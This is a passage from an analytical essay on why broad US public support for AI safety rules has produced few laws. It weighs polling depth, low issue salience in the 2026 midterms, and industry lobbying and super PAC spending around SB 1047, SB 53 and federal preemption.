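Polls by the bill's supporters also differed from one another. A May poll for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, found 77% support. The institute found 65% in early August and 70% later that month. In its early August poll, after hearing both sides, 55% of respondents wanted to keep the bill as it was and 23% wanted to soften it.

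Opinion on whether California should act at all depended even more on the question asked. In Rosenblatt's poll, 51% said AI safety policy was best handled at the federal level and 25% chose the state level. When the September poll asked what should happen if Congress remained inactive, 47% wanted California to take the lead and 34% still wanted to leave the matter to the federal government.

### Support after hearing both sides

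If most support for AI rules came from people who had not thought about the drawbacks, it should fall when they hear them. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation designs its surveys to test this. Respondents read a briefing on a proposal and the strongest arguments on each side before they make a decision. Experts from both sides check the text beforehand.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports such a survey of 1,202 adults from July 30 to August 7, 2025. It covered AI that helps make important decisions about people, for example in health care, banking and hiring. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulating it convincing, including that caution would hurt innovation and that companies could deal with risks faster than the government.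 The arguments for regulation convinced 77% to 84%. At least a third of respondents must therefore have found arguments on both sides convincing, just as Zaller would expect. Yet the final answers were lopsided:

| Proposal | Favored in 2024 | Favored in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision-making AI must pass a government test before use | 81% | 79% |
| Government may audit AI already in use and order fixes | 77% | 78% |
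| Companies must disclose training data to the government on request | 72% | 74% |
| Public deepfakes must carry a label | 83% | 80% |
| International treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% |

Support for testing and audits barely changed in 17 months. The program did not follow the same people, so stable totals could hide many individuals switching in both directions, the pattern Converse found. But random switching would tend to produce support near 50%, and support here is near 80%.

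The main weakness of this evidence is that the domestic proposals were not about frontier AI. A hiring program that discriminates is easier to picture than a general-purpose model that helps someone make a biological weapon. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* notes that support for AI applications can vary widely with the task and setting, so opinion on frontier testing might be less firm. Respondents also came from opt-in panels. They gave their decision only at the end, so the survey does not show how many changed their minds while taking it.

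### One question in several framings

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll did concern the most advanced AI. It asked about federal oversight in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Five of the eight were forced-choice questions:

| Oversight option | Alternative | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI's opportunities | 69% to 19% |
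| Formal review, like that for new drugs | A light touch | 68% to 20% |
| Required review | Voluntary review | 65% to 22% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% to 24% |

The other three each offered a single proposal to support or oppose, and between 59% and 71% of people were in support, so naming an alternative did not reduce support. Agreement bias may explain some of the higher figures for the poll's agree-or-disagree statements on human control, though those statements covered different subjects.

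A forced choice also makes it possible to estimate how much guessing there was. If everyone without a real opinion picked one of the two options at random, the guessers would divide about evenly. Even if all 8% who chose no regulation were guessing, only about another 8% would have chosen standards by chance, leaving 70% who meant it. The same calculation gives at least 43% real support for required over voluntary review. For the September 2024 question on SB 1047 it gives 37%, well below the headline figure of 62%. True support could be lower still if people without an opinion lean toward whichever option sounds safer.

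Like support for banning more powerful AI, support for banning local data centers depended on the alternative. It was 57% when the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the data center's AI had to meet safety, security and transparency requirements.

### The 2026 conjoint experiment

Even a forced-choice question can favor one answer through its wording. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, reduced this problem with a conjoint experiment, in which people compare pairs of invented proposals whose features a computer picks at random. They surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. Each proposal had three features:

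- Its aim was either to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation.
- Either governments or technology firms would write the rules.
- The rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

Respondents compared nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading about the benefits and risks of AI in each area. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

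The proposal's aim had the largest effect on people's choices. Across all seven countries, people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap would have been larger if both proposals had not had the same aim in roughly 43% of pairs. Where the aims differed, the figures imply that people picked the safety proposal about 60% of the time. The other two features each made a difference of about three points. Americans preferred safety more strongly than people in most of the other countries did, and they also preferred government rules to rules written by firms.

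A 60–40 preference is real but far smaller than Gallup's 80% to 9%. Careless answers probably explain some of the difference. In the American sample, 43.5% failed an attention check, although the check was demanding, and the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed. Respondents in the seven countries also chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, so for many people the preference for safety was only somewhat stronger than the tendency to choose the first option.

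The effects of topic order also suggest which preferences are firm. The preference for safety did not depend significantly on whether a topic came first, second or third. The preference for government over firms was about four points stronger when a topic came second than when it came first. That difference is larger than the average effect of about three points, so some respondents may have been forming their views on this question as they answered.

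### Changes in concern about AI

Shallow opinions should also be unstable over time. Researchers at the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI, wrote in a paper with two other organizations that concern about losing control of AI was "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). They found a mixed picture on AI harms more generally, with some polls suggesting a decline in concern. Some commentators cite the foundation for a finding that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. That fall would be good evidence of instability, but it doesn't match the foundation's own account.

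The Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries. AI made about a third of them hopeful about the future and a third fearful, and the rest were in between. Even so, people who wanted more AI regulation outnumbered those satisfied with current rules by three to one. Evidently, people can be uncertain about AI and still support regulating it.

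A message test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran with 1,063 Americans in October 2025 provides better evidence of shallowness. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages about AI risks and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. In the AI Policy Institute's poll eight months later, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should make sure it was addressed. Many of them are probably only mildly concerned. But the message test was about what would lead people to act, such as by signing a petition, and someone can want a law without being willing to campaign for it.

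General feelings about AI are harder to measure than views on rules. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) found Americans slightly more excited than concerned about AI. TechSpot reports that in Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. The two results cannot both accurately describe a settled public mood, although Pew has found much the same balance since August 2023.

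Opinion has recently shifted mostly toward greater concern. In Quinnipiac University (2026), the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in about a year. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so much of the increase probably came from people making up their minds. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 47% by 2026. Rutgers found that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% to 30% in less than two years. People can change their minds about AI, but these shifts give legislators little reason to expect support for rules to fade if they wait.

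Awareness of extreme risks from AI also seems to be growing, and agreement bias cannot be the reason. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise that awareness, asks people to name three things that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. The share who named AI or something similar rose from 24% in the group's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* to 34% in its later update. The samples are small (the group started with about 300 people recruited online), so the size of the increase is uncertain.

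### Firm and untested preferences

People most firmly prefer mandatory safety rules to letting companies regulate themselves. That preference held up against counterarguments in Maryland and under different framings in the AI Policy Institute's poll. It also appeared, though more weakly, in the conjoint experiment, which didn't ask about regulation in general terms. Testing before use and government audits were also popular after a debate, but only for AI that makes decisions about people. Support for state action, a new agency and bans depends much more on the alternatives and on who seems to be in favor.

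Respondents in these surveys didn't have to weigh frontier regulation against a realistic downside, such as a year's delay in a medical tool or the loss of a particular number of jobs. The Maryland researchers also didn't ask about a pause in AI development, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, or a federal law that overrides state ones. A good poll on the FRONTIER Act would describe its audits, fines and preemption clause and present both sides' arguments before people answered. Support might well be closer to the 48% who sided with SB 1047's backers than to the 78% who prefer standards to no regulation.

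Shallow support could explain why California's governor felt free to veto SB 1047, since a third of Californians had no opinion on whether he should sign it. It doesn't explain well why there is no federal testing requirement, because Congress could have passed a modest one that most people still favor after hearing the objections.

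## The view that low salience lets officials ignore the majority

Most Americans could sincerely want AI safety rules and still have little effect on the law, because few of them base their vote on the issue. When pollsters in 2026 asked what mattered most, no more than about 3% of people named AI, technology or data centers. More than half of voters told exit pollsters in November that data centers were a major factor in their vote, but their main worries seem to have been electricity bills and local building plans rather than frontier AI. Low salience is therefore a good explanation for why Congress has passed no frontier AI law. It explains the veto of SB 1047 less well, because it shows why Newsom risked little politically by vetoing the bill but not why he wanted to.

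### Why ignoring a large majority can be cheap

Elected officials want to win their next election, so they avoid decisions that would lose them votes. But an unpopular decision loses votes only if people notice it, care about it more than whatever else separates the candidates, and can vote for an opponent who would have decided differently. Few voters meet all three conditions on AI rules. An official can therefore ignore an 80% majority and lose few votes, and a fairly weak reason to do so may be enough, such as an adviser's doubts or a company's complaint.

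Voting on AI is especially hard because there is no clear alternative. For *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026), Daniller, Cerda and colleagues asked 3,554 adults in July which party they agreed with on each of 12 policy areas. On AI, 51% said neither. The next highest share saying neither was 33%, on the budget deficit. Someone who wants looser abortion laws can usually vote for Democrats, but someone who wants stricter AI rules has had no obvious party to vote for.

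The Fox News poll found an 80% to 19% split on whether AI regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first. This split can illustrate how much a candidate loses by taking the unpopular side. Suppose 1% of voters choose a candidate on this question alone, divide in the same proportions, and would otherwise have split evenly. The candidate on the popular side gets 0.80 points of the total vote from them and the other gets 0.19, which shifts the margin by about 0.6 points. If 10% of voters decide this way, the margin shifts by about 6 points. Very few races are close enough for 0.6 points to matter, but 6 points would decide many competitive ones.

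The result also depends on which side cares more. If 1% of the majority and 5% of the minority choose a candidate based on the issue, the popular side gets 0.80 points and the unpopular side 0.95, so a candidate loses votes by agreeing with most of the public. This is a common explanation for why Congress has rejected popular gun laws. But there is little sign of a similar bloc of voters against AI rules. The most determined opponents are companies and investors, who have few votes but can afford many lobbyists.

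### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains how policy gets made when voters aren't watching. Culpepper, a political scientist, studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes. Workers may lose their jobs, but the public rarely follows the rules that govern takeovers. Political parties had little to gain from the subject and mostly left it alone. Managers understood it far better than legislators, who tended to defer to them. Organized managers therefore usually got the rules they wanted.

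Once executive pay made headlines, by contrast, politicians competed to look tough on it, and the managers' expertise counted for less. Culpepper attributed business's power on quiet issues mainly to lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, and much less to campaign donations. If he is right, AI companies could prevail on obscure questions without spending anything on elections.

Much of frontier AI policy is obscure in this way. Few voters have a view on whether a law should apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or on what an auditor should be able to see, and legislators get much of their information about frontier models from the companies that build them. The state laws that passed after SB 1047 fit the theory fairly well. They mostly require what leading developers were already doing, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law.

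The theory fits other parts of the record less well. Culpepper judged an issue's salience by its newspaper coverage, and by that standard AI has been highly salient for years. The 2025 moratorium was also a technical measure that many AI companies wanted, yet it lost 99 to 1. Child-safety groups, musicians and state officials defeated it while most voters were thinking about other things. When voters pay little attention to an issue, organized groups decide it, but business groups do not always win.

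### What people name without a list

Open questions give the lowest figures for AI's salience, because respondents have to think of the issue themselves. Every month, Gallup (2026) asks a random sample of adults, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People can give more than one answer, and Gallup sorts them under headings. From January to July 2026, "advancement of computers/technology" drew 1% in April and less than 0.5% in every other month. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows it at 1% in August and September, as in December 2025. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% named the cost of living.

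There is no heading for AI, so some people worried about it may have been counted under other headings. Someone who fears losing work to a chatbot might be under "unemployment/jobs", and someone angry about a data center might be under the cost of living. But the jobs heading never drew more than 3% between January and September. Even if all of those answers had been about AI, jobs and technology together would have come to only about 3% in any month. Some answers under larger headings, such as poor leadership, could also have been about AI, but it's impossible to tell from the published figures how many.

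Other open-ended questions give similar results. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 2,000 registered voters in December 2025 to name the most important political issue, and the share who named technology rounded to 0%. Daniller and colleagues asked registered voters which one issue they would most like to hear congressional candidates discuss. Economic issues came first with 29%, and AI did not reach 4%.

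These low figures don't prove that officials can ignore AI. In Gallup's September poll, abortion also drew only 1% and guns less than 0.5%, though few politicians would feel free to ignore either. Both issues have organized groups that tell supporters how candidates voted, and the parties take clearly different positions on them. AI had much less of this organization and party division, so the 1% is a better guide to AI's influence than to abortion's.

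### How Blue Rose ranked AI above abortion

Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, used a method called MaxDiff and found that AI mattered more to respondents than those open questions suggest. In a typical MaxDiff survey, the pollster shows each person a few items from a long list, asks which is most and which is least important, then repeats this with different items. A statistical model combines everyone's choices into a score for each item. In Blue Rose's version, people were asked which issue was the most important facing America.

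Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues and found that it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI ranked above guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion.

The ranking measures how important people think an issue is on average, which is different from how many people would base their vote on it. Suppose a tenth of the public think abortion matters more than anything else and everyone else puts it near the bottom, while nearly everyone puts AI a little below the middle. AI could easily score higher, but abortion would decide more votes. The rise in AI's ranking is probably more informative than its position.

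ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) dismissed the Blue Rose report as a Democratic messaging document built on leading questions. ITIF, a think tank usually skeptical of technology regulation, has a point about some of the questions. One made people choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and letting technology companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". But the question behind the ranking was neutral, so this criticism does little to undermine the ranking.

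The Blue Rose report also shows a problem with asking people how much they care. In its March survey, 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job within a year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about losing one at all. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who fears losing a job to AI also fears losing a job. Some people seem to express concern about whatever they are asked about. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Voters can want a candidate to have a plan without caring much about the issue, so that figure is a poor guide to how many will base their vote on it.

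### The November 2026 election

Pollsters got very different figures for how much AI and data centers influenced the midterms. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects most of the results below. The figure from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, comes from *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

| Poll | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NBC exit poll | How big a factor were AI and data centers in your vote for Congress? | 23% crucial, 33% major |
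| AP Voter Poll | The same kind of question about AI data centers | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, half the sample | How much did candidates' positions on data centers influence your vote? | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| TrueDot, other half | Did those positions influence your vote at all? If so, how much? | 33% said they influenced it |
| TrueDot, whole sample | Which of 15 issues was most important in your vote? | 3% data centers |
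| Cygnal | What drove your vote? | 1% AI |

TrueDot's experiment explains much of the disagreement. The company divided its 1,952 registered voters at random, so the 24-point gap between the two halves came almost entirely from the wording. Asking how much something matters implies that it matters somewhat, and many people go along with that. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in making data centers look unimportant, but the 3% figure matches NBC's own October poll, in which 3% of voters considered AI data centers the top issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

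CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. CBS and NBC have long used the same exit poll, so this is probably not independent support for NBC's figure. Lundry notes that about 90% of voters in the NBC poll called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and almost as many said the same about the cost of living. Over 70% said so about the war in Iran, and over 70% about immigration enforcement. NBC's 56% for data centers looks fairly low by comparison.

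In the CBS exit poll, 62% of Republicans did not want a data center in their community, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party's candidates. In the Ohio Senate race, CBS News found that opponents of local data centers voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown. That doesn't show that the issue won Brown their votes, because Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers.

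It is also unclear whether campaigning on data centers worked. Democrats who featured them in advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so Democrats could not easily stand out on the issue. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to run such advertisements. But PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long Republican control took hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms.

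The parties did become easier to tell apart on data centers. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) describes a Hart Research exit poll in which battleground voters preferred Democrats on the issue by 21 points, although neither party had led in August. Climate Power, a clean-energy advocacy group, released the poll and chose which results to emphasize, so the true lead may be smaller.

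Data centers probably decided a few percent of votes and had some influence on perhaps a third. That is still a large change from 2024, when hardly anyone would have mentioned them. If 3% of voters chose a candidate based on an issue that split the public 80 to 19, the popular side would gain about 1.8 points, which a candidate in a close race would want.

### Whether anger about data centers helps frontier safety

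None of these results shows how many people based their vote on frontier AI rules. Anger about data centers will help those rules only if voters connect the two, and most of the evidence suggests that the connection is weak.

When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23% said higher electricity bills, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. Only 15% said AI harms. In Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), people compared random pairs of concerns about data centers and chose higher utility bills 64% of the time, more often than any other concern.

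An official can deal with most of these concerns without regulating frontier AI. Climate Power urged the new Democratic majority to make technology companies pay for the power and grid equipment they need, run new data centers on clean energy, and give communities a say. A company could meet these demands and still release a dangerous model. Opposition to data centers also depends heavily on location. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 65% opposed one in their own town. People who mainly feared AI would presumably object to data centers wherever companies built them.

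There is some evidence of a wider dislike of the industry. Cygnal's respondents rarely said AI had driven their vote, but when the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Mills also quotes Andrew Mamo, a campaign adviser, who heard voters complain that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. A politician could probably turn those feelings into support for frontier rules, but few voters seem to have made the connection themselves.

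Concern about jobs is more closely linked to frontier AI, since more capable models can do more kinds of work, and it is growing. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. But testing whether a model can help make bioweapons doesn't protect jobs. Slower development might, so worries about jobs could build more support for a slowdown than for audits or testing. Politicians could also respond to those worries without slowing AI development. In Blue Rose's March survey, 54% wanted the government to prioritize creating good jobs for people who lose theirs to AI.

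Blue Rose also tested messages that candidates for governor could use. A promise of human oversight for important decisions about health care, jobs and legal rights raised support by 1.9 points, and a message about scams and deepfakes raised it by 1.7. Two messages against data centers raised it by only 0.6 points each. AI rules appear to win candidates support, at least in a survey, but the most effective messages were about harms that people can easily picture happening to them.

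### Inaction and the veto

Low salience explains inaction well because most bills die unless someone pushes hard for them, and voters can't easily tell whom to blame when one fails. R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that voters can punish a politician for a bad result only if they can trace it to something the politician visibly did. Hardly anyone could trace the lack of a federal testing law to a particular member of Congress.

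Newsom vetoed SB 1047 alone and published his reasons, so anyone could trace the bill's end to him. Low salience can still explain why he had little to fear. In the September 2024 poll that Dean Ball helped write, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. If 1% of voters had chosen a candidate based on the bill, in those proportions, the veto would have lost him about 0.4 points. He had won reelection in 2022 by about 18 points and could not run for a third term.

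But signing the bill would not have lost Newsom many votes either. Low salience leaves an official free to oppose the majority or side with it, so Newsom's choice must have had another cause, such as his objections to the bill, pressure from companies or concern for California's economy. He also signed SB 53 a year later, when very few people were naming technology as an important issue. The change in the bill explains his change of position better than any change in salience. Culpepper's theory helps here because it predicts that the version business finds easier to accept will become law.

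Arnold's theory also suggests that ignoring inattentive voters is riskier than it seems from the few votes the issue now decides. He thought legislators worry about how those voters would react if an opponent later told them about a decision. After an AI disaster, an opponent could use an official's veto of a safety bill in an effective attack ad. An official who accepts that risk is betting that no disaster will happen before they leave office.

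In April 2026, few people in Congress seem to have thought the risk was urgent. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms, and 93% named inflation while 6% named AI or data centers. The election has probably raised the 6% figure. If officials respond by making technology companies pay for their own electricity but don't regulate frontier models, the low-salience view will look stronger, because they will have acted on the part of AI policy that voters were watching.

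## The view that industry money blocks the majority

Industry money explains the content of AI laws better than it explains why Congress has passed so few, though many supporters of AI regulation blame it when popular rules fail. Companies, investors and advocacy groups have spent well over $200 million on AI lobbying and elections since the start of 2025. Companies have helped weaken particular bills, most clearly SB 1047. But Congress refused to block state AI laws when several of the largest companies asked it to, and both supporters and opponents of regulation have put AI money into elections.

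### Why a few companies can out-organize a large majority

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake usually organize better than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a safety law would be worth $20 a year to each of 260 million adults and would cost five AI companies $200 million a year each. The public would gain $5.2 billion a year and the companies would lose $1 billion. A company that reduced the law's chance of passing by ten percentage points would save an expected $20 million a year, enough to pay for a large team of lobbyists. A citizen whose letter raised that chance by one in a million would gain an expected two-thousandths of a cent a year. The citizen would also get the full benefit of everyone else's letters without writing one.

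Large groups do sometimes organize. Olson pointed to unions and professional associations, which offer members benefits that outsiders can't get. The political scientist Jack Walker later found that many citizen groups depend on foundations and rich donors instead of ordinary members. AI safety groups mostly fit Walker's description. They give the majority some organized representation in Washington, though much less than the companies have.

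### Gilens and Page

The best-known evidence that organized and wealthy interests prevail is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in federal policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated how many people supported it at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile. They also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups were for or against it. Then they used all three to predict which changes happened:

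| Predictor | Effect by itself | Effect with the other two included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support at the median income | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Support at the 90th percentile | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Balance of interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Each number is roughly how much the chance of adoption rises, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the predictor goes from its lowest value to its highest. Middle-income opinion seems important when it is the only predictor, but its effect almost disappears in the full model. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and that they get what they want mostly when richer people want it too. Even changes that 80% of the public favored happened only about 43% of the time.

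Later researchers found problems with the comparison between income groups. Middle-income and affluent opinion were highly correlated (0.78), so the model had few disagreements it could use to separate their effects. Omar Bashir (2015) showed with simulations that the method could badly underestimate middle-income influence. He also noted that the three predictors together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two income groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The affluent got their way on 53% of those, and the middle on 47%. Peter Enns (2015) argued that the two groups' preferences were so similar that policy would have been much the same whichever group officials followed.

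These criticisms weaken the finding on interest groups less. That finding is also more relevant to AI, because the affluent people in the study had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, and there is little reason to think they share the interests of an AI company's investors.

### Whether the richer side wins

Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues tested the effect of resources more directly in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists what they were working on and followed the resulting 98 issues, many of them obscure, for four years. Policy did not change on about 60% of the issues. The side with more money and lobbyists won only slightly more often, partly because the two sides were usually mixed coalitions with fairly similar resources. Another reason was that existing policy already reflected earlier lobbying, so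 rich groups often just had to defend it. The weak correlation between resources and winning therefore doesn't show that money never mattered.

The distinction between defending policy and changing it applies to AI. Companies that oppose a frontier safety law win if nothing passes, whereas companies that want preemption need Congress to pass something. If money were decisive, companies should do well at both. So far Congress has passed neither a frontier safety law nor preemption, which is what the advantage of the status quo would produce even if nobody spent anything.

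Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) examined issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position between 1953 and 1996. Smith found that politicians pay more attention to voters on the issues that unite business, such as labor law and corporate taxes, because those issues also tend to be visible and partisan. Business does better on narrow questions that the public doesn't notice, as Culpepper also found. On that reasoning, AI companies should have more success shaping the definition of a covered model than winning a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

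### Federal lobbying on AI

The number of federal lobbyists working on AI has nearly tripled since 2022. *Generative Influence*, a study for Public Citizen, counted 3,570 in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026). The number of clients rose from just over 300 to more than 1,000 over the same period. Corporations and their trade groups did 82% of the hiring. The Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

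Tanglis and O'Grady write that this surge "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but they did not test whether it changed any decision. Their count includes anyone who reported lobbying at least once on AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers, so it covers lobbyists for Walmart and the American Hospital Association. Few of the lobbyists' clients had much at stake in frontier safety rules, and some wanted tighter restrictions on AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect its members' copyrights from AI companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

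Bloomberg Government found that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That total excludes companies' own staff lobbyists but can include fees for other issues listed on the same form. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that the firms earned more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million in early 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million that Bloomberg Government had called a record for the end of that year. The two counts probably used different methods, so only the growth within each is reliable. More than 100 clients were new, including some startups that wanted to sell AI tools to the government.

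Spending by individual companies is a better guide to what the industry is doing:

- Eleven of the largest technology and AI companies, with their trade associations, spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier, as Issue One (2026) found.
- OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, up 61% in a year, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).
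- Meta alone spent $5.9 million in that quarter, more than any other large technology company, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

All of these totals cover lobbying on every subject, including taxes and antitrust.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic has supported several AI safety bills, and it spent more than OpenAI on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. That lobbying covered subjects including AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

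Steinhauser is right about the imbalance in access, though. Fortune (2026) reported that six AI and technology companies had 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. This access gives companies the kind of influence Culpepper described, which doesn't depend on donations.

### What companies asked for on the main bills

The largest AI companies disagreed about SB 1047. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier models, and Meta objected to the bill's effect on developers who release models openly. Elon Musk supported the bill. In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support it if the legislature dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and most penalties for conduct that had not yet caused harm. After the August amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that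 the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) calls this tentative support.

Anthropic also endorsed SB 53. OpenAI did not endorse it and asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law allows something similar only for incident reports, where a state office may accept compliance with equivalent federal rules. In New York, the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, called the original RAISE Act unworkable.

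Preemption was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). OpenAI and Google both asked the White House for it that March. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium as too blunt. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the large technology companies, names Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft as supporters of "blanket" preemption. That description may be too simple, since companies that support preemption may want a single national standard rather than no standard at all.

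### Requests that succeeded and requests that didn't

A company may benefit from an official's decision without having influenced it. The case for influence is stronger if the company asked for something specific beforehand and got nearly the same thing, and the official had no other obvious reason to agree.

The SB 1047 amendments are the clearest example of industry influence. Anthropic requested changes in a public letter, the legislature made several of them within weeks, and Wiener said he had accepted a number of the company's proposals. The bill lost some of its enforcement powers as a result. But Anthropic persuaded legislators with detailed arguments and the prospect of its support, and there is no sign that campaign money played a part. Wiener also had his own reason to compromise because he wanted the bill signed.

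It is harder to say how much companies influenced the veto. They asked Newsom for it, but Nancy Pelosi and some prominent AI researchers also opposed the bill. Newsom's main objection was that the bill judged models by size, whereas OpenAI had argued for leaving frontier rules to Congress. He did mention how many leading AI companies were in California, which suggests another source of business power. Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that officials look after business without much prompting because they depend on it for jobs and tax revenue. California collects a great deal of tax from its technology industry, so a governor might worry about losing that revenue even if no company hired a lobbyist.

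The changes to the RAISE Act are an intermediate case. Industry groups objected to the bill, and Hochul then replaced most of it with language from a California law that leading companies had already come to accept. The industry probably had some influence, but a governor who wanted a defensible compromise might have chosen the same text, since California's was the only frontier AI law in the country.

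Nvidia also got the results it wanted on chip exports. Bloomberg Government reports that the company won approval to sell AI chips to China and that lawmakers dropped limits on such sales from the defense bill. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued publicly for both. President Trump also had his own reasons to allow the sales, including a share of the revenue for the government.

The December 2025 order against state AI laws gave supporters of preemption part of what they wanted. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, Bloomberg Government reports. But this is poor evidence that the donation bought the order, because the administration's July 2025 AI plan had already proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws, and donors often give to politicians who agree with them.

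Companies have also lost some important fights. Congress rejected preemption twice in 2025, although several of the world's richest companies wanted it. Oprysko reports that Anthropic hired lobbying firms in 2026, including Ballard Partners, which has ties to Trump. The Commerce Department still forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models that June.

### Leading the Future and Public First

The AI industry began spending heavily on elections in August 2025, when investors and executives launched Leading the Future. This super PAC network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and that the Brockmans are also among its biggest donors. Axios' *AI influence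 network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million.

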